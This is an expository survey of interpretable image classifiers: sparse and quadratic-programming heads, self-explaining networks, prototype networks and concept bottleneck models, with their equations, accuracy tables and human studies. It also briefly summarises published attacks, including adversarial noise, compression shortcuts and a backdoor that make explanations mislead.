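The evidence from text is better. Researchers already knew that Toxic-BERT, a language model trained to detect toxic comments, treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. With a sparse head, such words made up 27 per cent of the words most associated with the model's main features for toxicity. They made up only 7.5 per cent for the ten most heavily weighted features of the original head, so a reader could easily have missed the bias.

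The sparse head also revealed a problem in a later version of the model, which its developers had trained to avoid this bias. In that version, identity words made up 43 per cent of the words for features that counted against toxicity. Wong and colleagues then added the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the model had classified correctly. This changed the classification to "non-toxic" for 74.4 per cent of the comments with the sparse head and 62.2 per cent with the original head. The sparse head had therefore led them to a fault that they could confirm using the original head alone.

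The third study was about errors. Suppose a classifier predicts class p for a photograph whose label is t. Feature j helps p against t by

γⱼ = (wₚⱼ − wₜⱼ)zⱼ,

which is its contribution to the difference between the two logits. If zⱼ is 2 and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the feature gives p an advantage of 1.6. If p is ahead of t by only 1, setting this feature to zero puts t ahead. For the adversarially trained network with its sparse head, setting the single feature with the largest γ to zero corrected 26 per cent of all errors, or 5,673 photographs.

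Workers then judged 1,330 of these photographs without knowing the label or the prediction. Each task showed them the feature that most favoured the correct class and a second feature, which was either the one that caused the error or a random one. They said the feature that caused the error matched the photograph in 70.7 per cent of cases, compared with 16.6 per cent for a random feature. In 60.1 per cent of cases, they thought the feature that caused the error matched better than the feature for the correct class. Many errors therefore seem to come from something a person can see in the photograph. But the control is weak, because a random feature may not be active in the photograph. Using a random feature that was also active would have tested more strictly whether workers could recognise the one that mattered.

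### Training the features to fit five weights

A list of 20 to 40 features per class is still long. Thomas Norrenbrock, Bodo Rosenhahn and colleagues at Leibniz University Hannover aim for five, a limit they take from research on how many things a person can consider at once. A frozen network loses too much accuracy with so few features per class, so they fix a sparse head and then retrain the encoder to adapt its features to the head.

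Their first version, SLDD-Model (2022), uses the elastic-net solver to select 50 features and about five weights per class before retraining. Q-SENN (2024) restricts the weights to one positive value, its negative, and zero, and repeats the training in several rounds. QPM (2025), the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, allows only the weights 0 and 1 and has no constants. Each logit is then the plain sum of the features in the class's set Sₖ:

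ℓₖ = sum of zⱼ over the five features j in Sₖ.

The first of three steps in building QPM is to train an ordinary dense classifier with an additional diversity loss. Each feature is the average of a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the feature responds at each place in the image. The diversity loss increases when several active, heavily weighted features respond at the same place, so training favors features that respond to different parts of a bird over several that all respond to its beak. For ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues start from an existing network instead.

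The second step selects features and assigns them to classes. Let s_d be 1 if the model keeps feature d and 0 if not, and let w_cd be 1 if class c uses feature d. The model maximises

Σ a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ r_de s_d s_e + Σ b_d s_d

under the conditions that it keeps exactly 50 features, that every class uses exactly five of them, and that no two classes use the same five. Fifty features allow about 2.1 million different sets of five, so even 1,000 classes leave plenty of choice. This is a quadratic program because the objective multiplies unknowns in pairs. Its three terms have different purposes:

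- a_cd is the correlation, across the training images, between feature d and membership of class c. The first term therefore favours features that indicate the classes that use them.
- r_de is high if features d and e correlate with the same classes. The second term discourages keeping both.
- b_d is high if feature d responds in a small area of the image. The third term favours local features, which are easier to locate on a heat map.

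A small case shows why the second term matters. Suppose the model may keep two of three features and must give one each to "hawk" and "owl":

| Feature | Correlation with "hawk" | Correlation with "owl" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The correlations total 1.10 if the model uses feature 1 for hawks and feature 2 for owls, and 1.05 if it uses features 1 and 3. But features 1 and 2 have nearly the same profile and probably respond to the same thing. If the penalty for this overlap is more than 0.05, the model keeps features 1 and 3. On bird photographs, omitting this penalty reduced QPM's accuracy from 85.1 to 84.4 per cent and made the final features more alike.

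Norrenbrock and colleagues could not solve the full program exactly, so they solved a relaxed version and added the violated conditions back in rounds. This took less than 4 hours for data sets with about 200 classes and about 11 hours for ImageNet.

The third step retrains the encoder for 40 passes through the data while the assignment stays fixed. The table gives accuracies on CUB-2011 (photographs of 200 bird species), Stanford Cars (196 car models) and ImageNet. All the models use ResNet-50.

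| Model | Features in total | Features per class | CUB-2011 | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Elastic net, frozen features | 807 to 1,627 | 5 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

QPM loses 1.5 points of accuracy on birds, 0.3 on cars and 1.9 on ImageNet. The frozen network with the same number of weights per class loses 8.6, 5.3 and 18.1 points, although it may draw on many more features in total. Letting the encoder adapt therefore avoids most of the accuracy loss from a five-weight limit. The gain from exact 0-or-1 weights is smaller. QPM is slightly ahead of Q-SENN on birds and cars and slightly behind on ImageNet, where Q-SENN can also use negative weights.

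### Comparing two classes

Equal weights make it easy to compare classes. In the ImageNet model, Rottweiler and Doberman share four of their five features. These cancel in the difference between the logits, which leaves

ℓ_Rottweiler − ℓ_Doberman = zₐ − z_b,

where a and b are the two features that they don't share. The heat maps for both lie on the dog's head. When a photograph showed a Doberman without its head, the model called it a Rottweiler, an error that a reader of the equation could have expected. In the bird model, the only difference between the shiny cowbird and the bronzed cowbird is a feature that responds to the red eye. Human annotations also list the eye as the only thing that distinguishes these two species.

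For the 25 pairs of bird species that are most alike according to human annotations, Norrenbrock and colleagues divided the similarity of the species' weights in the head by their annotated similarity. The result was 47.9 per cent for QPM, 34.0 per cent for the original network and 23.4 per cent for Q-SENN. QPM gives each class five equal weights, so the similarity of two classes is the number of features they share divided by five. Even these pairs therefore share, on average, at most 2.4 of their five features in QPM.

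CHiQPM, a later model from the same group, produces more pairs of classes that are easy to compare because they differ in only one feature. In QPM, only about 26 of the 19,900 pairs of species (0.13 per cent) do so, according to *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025). CHiQPM first finds the pairs of classes that are most similar in the dense network, then requires the quadratic program to produce at least that many pairs that share all but one feature. It also passes the features through a ReLU, so a feature can count for a class but never against it, and adds a loss meant to bring the features closer to human concepts. The paper reports that CHiQPM keeps 99 per cent of the accuracy of uninterpretable models and more than halves the remaining gap on ImageNet.

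CHiQPM can also give a list of classes instead of a single answer. It ranks each class's features by their activation in the photograph and returns every class whose strongest features match those of the top prediction, in the same order. For a bronzed cowbird with a pale eye, the network found clear evidence of a black bird but hardly any of a red eye, so it returned several black species, including the correct one. How many features must match depends on how often the user wants the list to contain the correct class.

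### Why sharing does not ensure a single meaning

The limit of 50 features is meant to prevent trivial explanations. With 1,000 features and 200 bird species, each species could have five features that detect only that species, so the prediction "hawk" would rest on five hawk detectors. This nearly happens in PIP-Net, a prototype network with 731 features for the same birds, where some features have 99 per cent of their activation on one species. With 50 features and five connections per species, each feature connects to an average of 20 bird species, or 100 classes on ImageNet.

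The fixed weights also rule out remixing the features, since the head can't be adjusted to undo it. As long as no column of the weight matrix is a linear combination of the others, the logits determine every feature exactly. The only remaining freedom is to add the same number to all 50 features, which raises every logit by five times that number and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

But a feature with a unique value can still have more than one meaning. Training rewards a feature for being high when a photograph shows any of its 20 species and low otherwise. If all 20 have a red eye and no other species does, a detector for red eyes meets this goal. If ten have a red eye and the other ten have webbed feet, a detector for "red eye or webbed feet" works equally well. Such a feature is polysemantic, and reading it as "red eye" would be wrong for ten of the 20 species.

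In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) expect most features to detect a few properties that several of their classes share. This is simpler, and therefore easier to learn, than detecting each class separately. Detecting one property shared by all of a feature's classes would be simpler still, but people could hardly name one that matters equally to 100 ImageNet classes.

### The mixed test with birds and cars

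Proving that a feature has several meanings is usually hard, because a network may group things by a property for which people have no word. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore merged the birds and the cars, which have almost nothing in common, into one data set of 396 classes. They trained QPM on it, again with 50 features and five per class. Birds and cars can share a colour, but colour does little to identify a car's model, because cars of the same model come in many colours. Many features served both birds and cars, so each of these almost certainly detects at least two things.

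MonoQPM then splits the features of the finished model without retraining it. It treats each feature separately:

1. It collects the training photographs of the feature's classes that the model classified correctly.
2. For each photograph, it records how large a part of every channel in the earlier layers was active, meaning above zero.
3. It compresses this record to a single number, using the combination that best separates the classes.
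4. It fits one, two, three or more bell-shaped clusters to these numbers and chooses how many to keep with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but charges for each additional cluster.
5. It treats each cluster as a concept and links a class to every concept in which enough of its photographs fall.

One feature of the bird model, for example, split into two concepts, white seabirds and sparrows. The parakeet auklet, a small seabird, belonged to both, with an average probability of 66 per cent for white seabirds and 34 per cent for sparrows.

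For each feature learned on the mixed data, Norrenbrock and colleagues calculated the percentage of class pairs in which both classes came from the same original data set. A feature with 20 bird classes and 20 car classes would score 49 per cent. Before splitting, the average was 62 per cent for ResNet-50, 57 for the smaller ResNet-34 and 56 for Inception-v3, another image network. After splitting, it was 100 per cent for all three, although MonoQPM had no information about which classes were birds.

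This is convincing evidence that the original features were polysemantic, but weaker evidence that MonoQPM separates meanings correctly elsewhere, because few contrasts are as easy as birds versus cars. In its third step, the method also uses the class labels to find the most discriminating combination, which helps it find clusters of classes. On ordinary data it found 2.6 concepts per feature for birds, 2.4 for cars and 4.9 for ImageNet, but there are no true counts to compare these with.

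A cluster may also reflect something the feature doesn't respond to, because the records in the second step describe activity across the earlier layers, not just the activity that drives one feature. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of a feature that MonoQPM split into white water birds and birds resembling flycatchers. The feature might respond to a different property in each group, or it might respond to the eye of every bird. In the second case, it has one meaning and the clusters only show that the birds look different.

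### Smaller prediction sets

Norrenbrock and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't depend on human names for concepts, so they measured whether splitting the features improves prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of possible classes for one photograph, made long enough that it includes the correct class at a chosen rate, called the coverage. They used adaptive prediction sets, a method that adds classes from most to least probable as long as their total probability doesn't exceed a threshold. They set the threshold using ten separate labeled photographs per class. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.90, the set contains the first two classes, since adding the third would bring the total to 0.95.

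Polysemantic features make these sets larger. Suppose gulls and sports cars share a feature. In QPM, a photograph of a gull activates the feature and raises the logits of the sports cars too. No sports car becomes the top prediction, but they take some probability from the likely classes, so the set needs more classes to reach the threshold. MonoQPM checks which of the feature's classes has the highest logit. If it is a gull, only classes linked to the same concept receive the activation, and the feature stays at its resting value for the others. This does not change the top prediction.

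On ImageNet, MonoQPM reached 88 per cent coverage with sets that were on average 66 per cent as large as QPM's. The next table compares the models' fuzziness, which is roughly the number of wrong classes in the set, averaged over all possible levels of coverage (lower is better). It also includes a simple baseline that splits features into an average of three groups of similar classes, judging similarity by the classes' weights in the original dense head.

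| Data | Original network | QPM | Simple grouping | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2.05 | 2.75 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Cars | 1.48 | 1.92 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| Birds and cars | 3.05 | 3.82 | 2.68 | 2.69 |
| ImageNet | 5.49 | 20.46 | 17.00 | 16.45 |

The baseline does about as well as MonoQPM, and better on cars. Yet it only groups classes that the dense network treats as similar, without taking into account what activates a feature, and Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that this favours good predictions by design. The shorter sets therefore support the claim that QPM's features serve several distinct groups of classes, but they don't establish that MonoQPM's concepts are what the network detects. MonoQPM has a clearer advantage on other measures. With a second method of building prediction sets, which applies one probability threshold to every class, it reduced fuzziness on ImageNet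 from 9.73 to 9.33, whereas the baseline increased it to 11.28. The baseline also usually made the predicted probabilities less accurate, while MonoQPM left them almost unchanged with ResNet-50.

MonoQPM found features with several concepts in all four architectures tested, but splitting them helped less in some. With Inception-v3, splitting made the probabilities for both birds and cars slightly less accurate. With Swin Transformer, which doesn't use ReLU, the adaptive sets for birds improved, but the threshold sets and the probabilities became worse, probably because the method relies on whether a channel is above zero. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest trying MonoQPM next on their group's DINO-QPM (2026), which adds a QPM head to a frozen foundation model, a large image network already trained for general use.

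A head that adds up five shared features often picks the right class, but it is much worse than the original network at ruling out the wrong ones. On ImageNet, QPM's top-1 accuracy is only 1.9 points lower than the original network's, while its fuzziness is almost four times as high. Even with the features split, fuzziness is still three times as high.

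## Self-explaining and prototype networks

QPM fixes the weights of its head and then lets the encoder adapt to them. Two older designs also sum contributions but change a different part of the classifier. A self-explaining neural network computes new weights for every input. A prototype network has fixed weights, but each of its factors is the similarity between part of the input image and part of a training image.

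### Weights that change with the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, replace the fixed weights of a linear head with the output of a second network, θ. The score for a class becomes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x),

where h₁(x), …, hₖ(x) are the latent factors. This form can express interactions that fixed weights cannot. In a model of re-arrest, for example, the number of prior offences could have a larger weight for a young defendant than for an old one.

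The formula alone doesn't constrain the model, because any neural network F can be written this way, with a single factor that always equals 1 and the weight θ₁(x) = F(x). The only explanation is then that factor 1 contributed the whole score. More informative factors do not solve the problem. If the factors are (2, 1) and the score is 3, the weights could be (1, 1), (0, 3) or (2, −1), so the contributions could be 2 and 1, 0 and 3, or 4 and −1. An ordinary linear head must use the same weights for every input, which rules out most of these choices, but θ can vary with the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, the model is "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network.

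They therefore add a penalty meant to keep θ nearly constant around each input. If the weights were constant, a small change in x could affect the score only through the factors. When the weights vary too, the product rule gives

∇f = Σ θᵢ∇hᵢ + Σ hᵢ∇θᵢ,

where ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each input. The terms θᵢ∇hᵢ describe the effect of changing factors, and the terms hᵢ∇θᵢ the effect of changing weights. The penalty measures the effect of the weights by subtracting the effect of the factors from the total:

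L_θ = ‖∇f − Σ θᵢ∇hᵢ‖

Training minimises the classification error plus λL_θ. In the example with a single constant factor, the penalty L_θ equals ‖∇F‖, so it is positive wherever the score changes with the input.

Suppose the score is x², the only factor is x, and the weight is also x. At x = 3 the weight is 3, but the slope of the score is 6. Raising x by 0.1 raises the score from 9 to 9.61, whereas the weight suggests a rise of only 0.3. The penalty at this point is 6 − 3 = 3.

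But a low penalty does not guarantee constant weights. If the model also has a factor that always equals 1, it can compute x² as 2x · x + (−x²) · 1. The weight of x is then 2x, which is the correct slope everywhere, so the penalty is zero even though the weight varies with x. The same construction works for any smooth function. At x = 3, the contributions are 18 and −9, and a reader learns little from them about how the model reached a score of 9. A low penalty therefore justifies reading the weights as the effects of small changes in the factors, but not reading the contributions as a full account of the score.

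### Learned factors and the effect of the penalty

For tabular data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the inputs themselves as factors. For images, they train h as the encoder of an autoencoder with few factors, and add a sparsity penalty so that the factors overlap less. They explain each factor by showing the training images on which it is highest. On MNIST, one factor was highest for diagonal strokes, mostly in sevens, and another for stylised twos. These interpretations come from looking at selected images, as they did for the autoencoders with linear heads.

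The available accuracies are:

| Data | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | λ = 0 | 99.11% |
| MNIST | λ = 1 | 98.7% |
| COMPAS | default settings | 82.02% |
| COMPAS | logistic regression | 78.54% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | default settings | 78.56% |

On MNIST, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, although this raised the number of errors by almost half. On COMPAS, varying weights helped compared with the fixed weights of logistic regression, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the penalty reduced accuracy, because logistic regression is the more constrained model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe accuracy on a further collection of small data sets as competitive.

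To measure stability, they searched the neighbourhood of each input x for the input x′ that maximises

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

A high value means that the weights change a lot while the factors hardly change. On COMPAS and a breast cancer data set, stronger penalties made the weights more stable but traded off against accuracy, though accuracy often improved at first. The pattern was similar on MNIST. On COMPAS, the model with the penalty also gave more consistent explanations for two people whose records differed only in race. The paper plots the stability results but doesn't give the numbers.

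The self-explaining networks were also much more stable than LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain a trained model by testing how it responds to altered inputs. The comparison put the self-explaining networks at a disadvantage, because the researchers could use gradients to find those networks' worst cases but searched for the other methods' worst cases with only 40 to 200 trials.

But the ratio doesn't measure whether the factors themselves are stable. If a tiny change to an image changes h(x) considerably, the denominator is large, so the ratio can be low even when the explanation is very different. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) describes attacks that exploit this weakness by making small changes to the input that substantially change the explanation but not the model's output. The attacks worked because the penalty had stabilised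 the weights but not the encoder.

### Factors that compare an image with training patches

A set of typical images shows what a learned factor responds to, but the model doesn't use those images when it classifies. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) makes examples part of the classification. Its prototypical part network, ProtoPNet, compares patches of a new photograph with stored patches and adds up the similarities. Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's designers, disputes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

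For a bird photograph, a convolutional network produces a 7 × 7 grid, with a vector of 128 to 512 numbers for each cell. Each prototype p is a vector of the same length. If d is the distance between p and the closest cell, the prototype's factor is

s = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the result finite. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2. Each of the 200 species in CUB-2011 has ten prototypes, so the model has 2,000 factors. A linear head without constants turns them into logits.

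Training has three stages:

1. The encoder and the prototypes train together while the head stays fixed. Each prototype has weight 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others. Besides cross-entropy, the loss includes a term that pulls some patch of every image towards a prototype of its species, and another that pushes all patches away from prototypes of other species.
2. The method replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its species. This step, called projection, gives every prototype a picture.
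3. The encoder and prototypes stay fixed while the head trains with an L1 penalty on the weights that began at −0.5. Most of these move close to zero, so the model relies less on arguments of the form "this is a hawk because it doesn't look like a duck".

Chen and colleagues display a prototype by drawing the smallest rectangle that encloses the most strongly activated 5 per cent of its training image. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity score of 6.5 with a prototype of that species' head and 4.4 with a prototype of its wing.

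Projection moves the prototypes, which could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the highest-scoring class leads by a large enough margin. The required margin is 2m ln((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. With ten prototypes per class, the margin is always more than 20 ln 2 ≈ 13.9, which is over twice the woodpecker's similarity to the head prototype. The theorem also assumes weights of 0 between a class and other classes' prototypes, whereas the first stage uses −0.5. The theorem offers some reassurance, but the accuracy measured after training is better evidence.

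Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary classifiers that used the same networks and the same cropped bird photographs:

| Network | Ordinary classifier | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

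The prototypes raised accuracy in the two weakest networks and lowered it by up to 3.5 points in the others. On cars, the difference was at most 3 points. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on cropped birds to 84.8 per cent. The combined score is still a sum of similarities, but it takes longer to read because it uses 30 prototypes per species.

### Whether the similarities match what people see

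A ProtoPNet explanation is useful only if patches that are close in the learned space also look alike to a person, and for the same reason. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) tested whether patches that are close in that space look alike, and whether patches that look alike are close.

They first made the network match patches that look different. For a correctly classified bird, they searched for faint noise that would move a prototype's best match to another part of the image, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head matched the photographed bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than the real head had before the noise was added. They could move the best match of at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5 per cent of 200 images with ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34.

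Such noise doesn't occur by accident, so their other test is more relevant to ordinary use. They trained ProtoPNet after applying strong but barely visible JPEG compression to the photographs of half the species, as might happen if the data came from two sources. With ResNet-34, accuracy was 82.1 per cent when the test photographs had the same compression as in training, but only 46.1 per cent on the originals. The network had evidently learned to use traces of the compression. Any image classifier could make this mistake, but ProtoPNet's explanation also hid it, because the pictures showed matching parts of birds and nothing to suggest that compression mattered.

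*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied how people use the explanations, with 50 Mechanical Turk participants in each study. Participants who saw one prediction at a time with its ProtoPNet explanation believed 73.2 per cent of the correct predictions and 53.6 per cent of the incorrect ones. With GradCAM, which draws a heat map for an ordinary network after training, participants believed 67.2 per cent of the incorrect predictions. When participants had to pick the correct prediction out of four using ProtoPNet's explanations, they succeeded 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On the same kind of task, participants using GradCAM succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time, so the prototypes conveyed some information, but less than the simpler heat maps did.

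Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. They found no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's scores and took this as a sign of a gap between people and the model. In the study with one prediction at a time, the rank correlation was −0.52 (p = 0.12), in the direction that agreement would produce. These values imply only about ten data points, too few to tell moderate agreement from none, which weakens the evidence for a gap. In the study with four predictions, the correlation was −0.25. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, it was 0.06.

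*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which tend to be unreliable. It also objects that participants did not follow the model's real procedure, because the studies hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class. The criticism of the ratings seems fair, but hiding the scores is easier to defend, because participants could otherwise have added them up to find the model's prediction without judging any pictures. The participants were also not bird experts, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the task was far from real use.

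The participants still valued explanations. They said a model without explanations would have to be, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses before they preferred it. Both figures exceed ProtoPNet's largest accuracy loss on birds. But the preference may be misplaced if the explanations also make people trust wrong predictions.

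### Classifying birds with pictures of cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked the projection step. They first trained ProtoViT, a later prototype network built on a vision transformer, to classify birds in the usual way. They then replaced each prototype with the closest patch from photographs of cars and fine-tuned the model. As a milder test, they did the same with bird species absent from the training data.

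| Transformer | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The best model lost only 1.5 points when it represented birds entirely by their resemblance to cars. For one least auklet, the most important evidence was its eye's similarity to a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

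The accuracy is less surprising if prototypes are thought of as landmarks, since a person can work out their position on a map from their distances to any three landmarks. If the encoder already separates the species, a linear head can locate an image from its similarities to 2,000 fixed points, even if the points come from cars. A simpler version of the attack, which assigned the car photographs to bird species at random and used them in place of the bird photographs in the projection step, worked much less well, with accuracies between 68.6 and 77.1 per cent. Each prototype could be matched only to patches from the cars assigned to its species, so the nearest patch was probably further away.

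The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that prototypes are meaningful. It doesn't show that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless, since the attackers deliberately replaced them. A plausible picture is only weak evidence of meaning, because people tend to find a resemblance once they look for one. Baniecki and Biecek noticed themselves doing this when they tried to explain why black wings matched black car doors.

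Researchers disagree about how widespread the problem is. Norrenbrock and colleagues conclude in the MonoQPM paper that people typically cannot predict the similarities, and call the result "deceptive interpretability". Hoffmann and colleagues are more cautious and say that ProtoPNets usually give understandable decisions. Their tests support the cautious view because they show that the explanations can fail under noise or biased data, but not how often the explanations mislead on ordinary photographs.

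### Repairs

Hoffmann and colleagues tried to remove both faults by changing the training. They addressed the noise by training the network on adversarially altered images. With ResNet-34, the success rate of their attack fell from 93.0 to 27.0 per cent, but accuracy fell from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent. They addressed the compression by randomly compressing training images of all species. This reduced accuracy far less, to 77.7 per cent on uncompressed photographs, about 2 points below that of a ProtoPNet trained on ordinary data. The similarities became steadier, though some unexplained changes remained. This remedy requires knowing in advance which irrelevant property the network might use.

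Another approach, proposed in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), is to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes after training, so that a reader has more information than the image patch alone. These explanations can help a reader notice a misleading match, but they do not change the match.

PIP-Net, which lets several classes share a prototype, changes how the model learns similarity. It trains the encoder to give matching representations to two altered versions of the same image, for example with different colours or crops, so that such changes matter less. As *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) explains, the prototypes then compete at each place in the image, and the model keeps each prototype's strongest match sₖ(x). The score for class c is

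ℓ_c(x) = Σ w_cₖsₖ(x), with every w_cₖ ≥ 0,

so, as in CHiQPM, no factor can count against a class.

PIP-Net has no projection step, so an attacker cannot swap its prototypes for cars in the same way. Baniecki and Biecek attacked it with a backdoor. They fine-tuned a skin-lesion model so that a small pattern in a corner of the image reversed the diagnosis while the explanation stayed nearly the same. With the ConvNeXt network, the pattern changed 91.0 per cent of predictions, and accuracy on normal images fell by only 0.1 points. This attack requires access to training, but medical images also contain accidental marks that coincide with a diagnosis. PIP-Net is also supposed to abstain when an image resembles none of its prototypes. In Baniecki and Biecek's tests, the medical models treated about 65 per cent of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

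Other proposals use human knowledge. Baniecki and Biecek mention ProtoPDebug, which lets people correct prototypes, and a 2025 method by Pach and colleagues that aligns prototypes with parts of objects and separates colour from other properties. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) proposes interactively aligning prototypes with individual users. Baniecki and Biecek consider labelled concepts safer than prototypes because a person can compare a named property with the image. However, they knew of no study that had tested such models against backdoors.

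## Concept bottleneck models with labelled concepts

People create the labelled concepts that Baniecki and Biecek recommend by annotating each training image with named properties as well as its class. A concept bottleneck model first predicts these properties and then predicts the class from them alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this idea, which researchers had used for faces and animals by 2009 but largely dropped when ordinary neural networks became more accurate.

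The encoder g turns an input x into k scores, one for each concept, and a label predictor f turns the scores into a class, so the whole model is f(g(x)). If f is linear, it is a linear head whose factors are all named concepts. Koh and colleagues' method can turn almost any network into such a model. It resizes one of the network's layers to k units and adds a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. Every training example must be annotated with k concept labels, though some later versions take their concepts from a language model instead.

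### Three ways to train the two parts

Let L_Y be the error in predicting the class and L_C the total error in predicting the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns to predict the class from the true concepts. The two parts first meet when the finished model classifies a new image.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores.
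- In joint training, both parts minimise L_Y + λL_C together.

Joint training produces an ordinary network when λ is near zero and approaches sequential training when λ is very large. For yes-or-no concepts, the sequential and joint models pass the logit of each concept to f, while the independent model trains f on zeros and ones.

One test used 36,369 knee X-rays. The model predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Here f was a small, nonlinear three-layer network. The other test used CUB-2011, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and f was a single linear layer. In the table, the X-ray errors are root mean square errors. Since the standard network has no concept scores, its concept errors come from linear probes.

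| Model | X-rays: grade | X-rays: concepts | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. The sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower than the standard network's with joint training and 6.5 points lower with independent training. The standard network had the same narrow layer and linear head and differed only in having no concept loss, so the drop comes from tying the layer to named factors rather than from the linear head.

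The probes also did badly on a self-explaining network trained on the X-rays (0.676), which suggests that such a network's learned factors don't match medical concepts unless it is trained with concept labels.

In the bird data, the concept labels depend only on the species. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all crows get that label. A network that recognises the species can therefore predict every concept label without detecting the concept in the image. Even so, the concepts gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. When Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing, the standard network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds and the joint model 48.2 per cent.

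### Correcting a concept by hand

A user who disagrees with a concept score can change it and let f recompute the class. With a linear head, the user can predict the result exactly. Suppose species A's score is 1.2 higher than species B's, and the model gives "red wing" a logit of −1, or a probability of 27 per cent. The user can see that the wing is red. Koh and colleagues set the logit of a confirmed concept to the 95th percentile of its values in training. If that is 3, the logit rises by 4. If the concept's weight is 0.5 for B and −0.1 for A, B gains 4 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 2.4 on A and now leads by 1.2.

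Koh and colleagues simulated such users by copying in the true labels. On X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. After they corrected several groups, the independent model's accuracy rose substantially. The joint model, the most accurate before corrections, did not improve. They suspected that the arbitrary choice of percentile was the cause. A joint model whose head received probabilities instead of logits handled corrections better, but its error before any correction was 22.4 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent with logits.

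On X-rays, too, a joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when it received the true concepts. Its concept scores had contained information that improved its predictions, and replacing them with the true values removed that information.

### How a score can carry more than its concept

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information beyond the concept and the head uses it. Suppose a model scores "has wings" at 0.55 for photographs of one bird species and 0.95 for another. Both scores are above 0.5, so both correctly indicate that the bird has wings. But a linear head with weight 10 and constant −7.5 turns the first score into a logit of −2 and the second into +2, so it separates the species perfectly even though both have wings.

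The explanation would be that wings count as evidence for the second species, which is false because the first species has them too. Correcting the scores also causes errors. If a user confirms that the bird has wings and sets both scores to 1, both logits become 2.5, and every bird of the first species is classified as the second.

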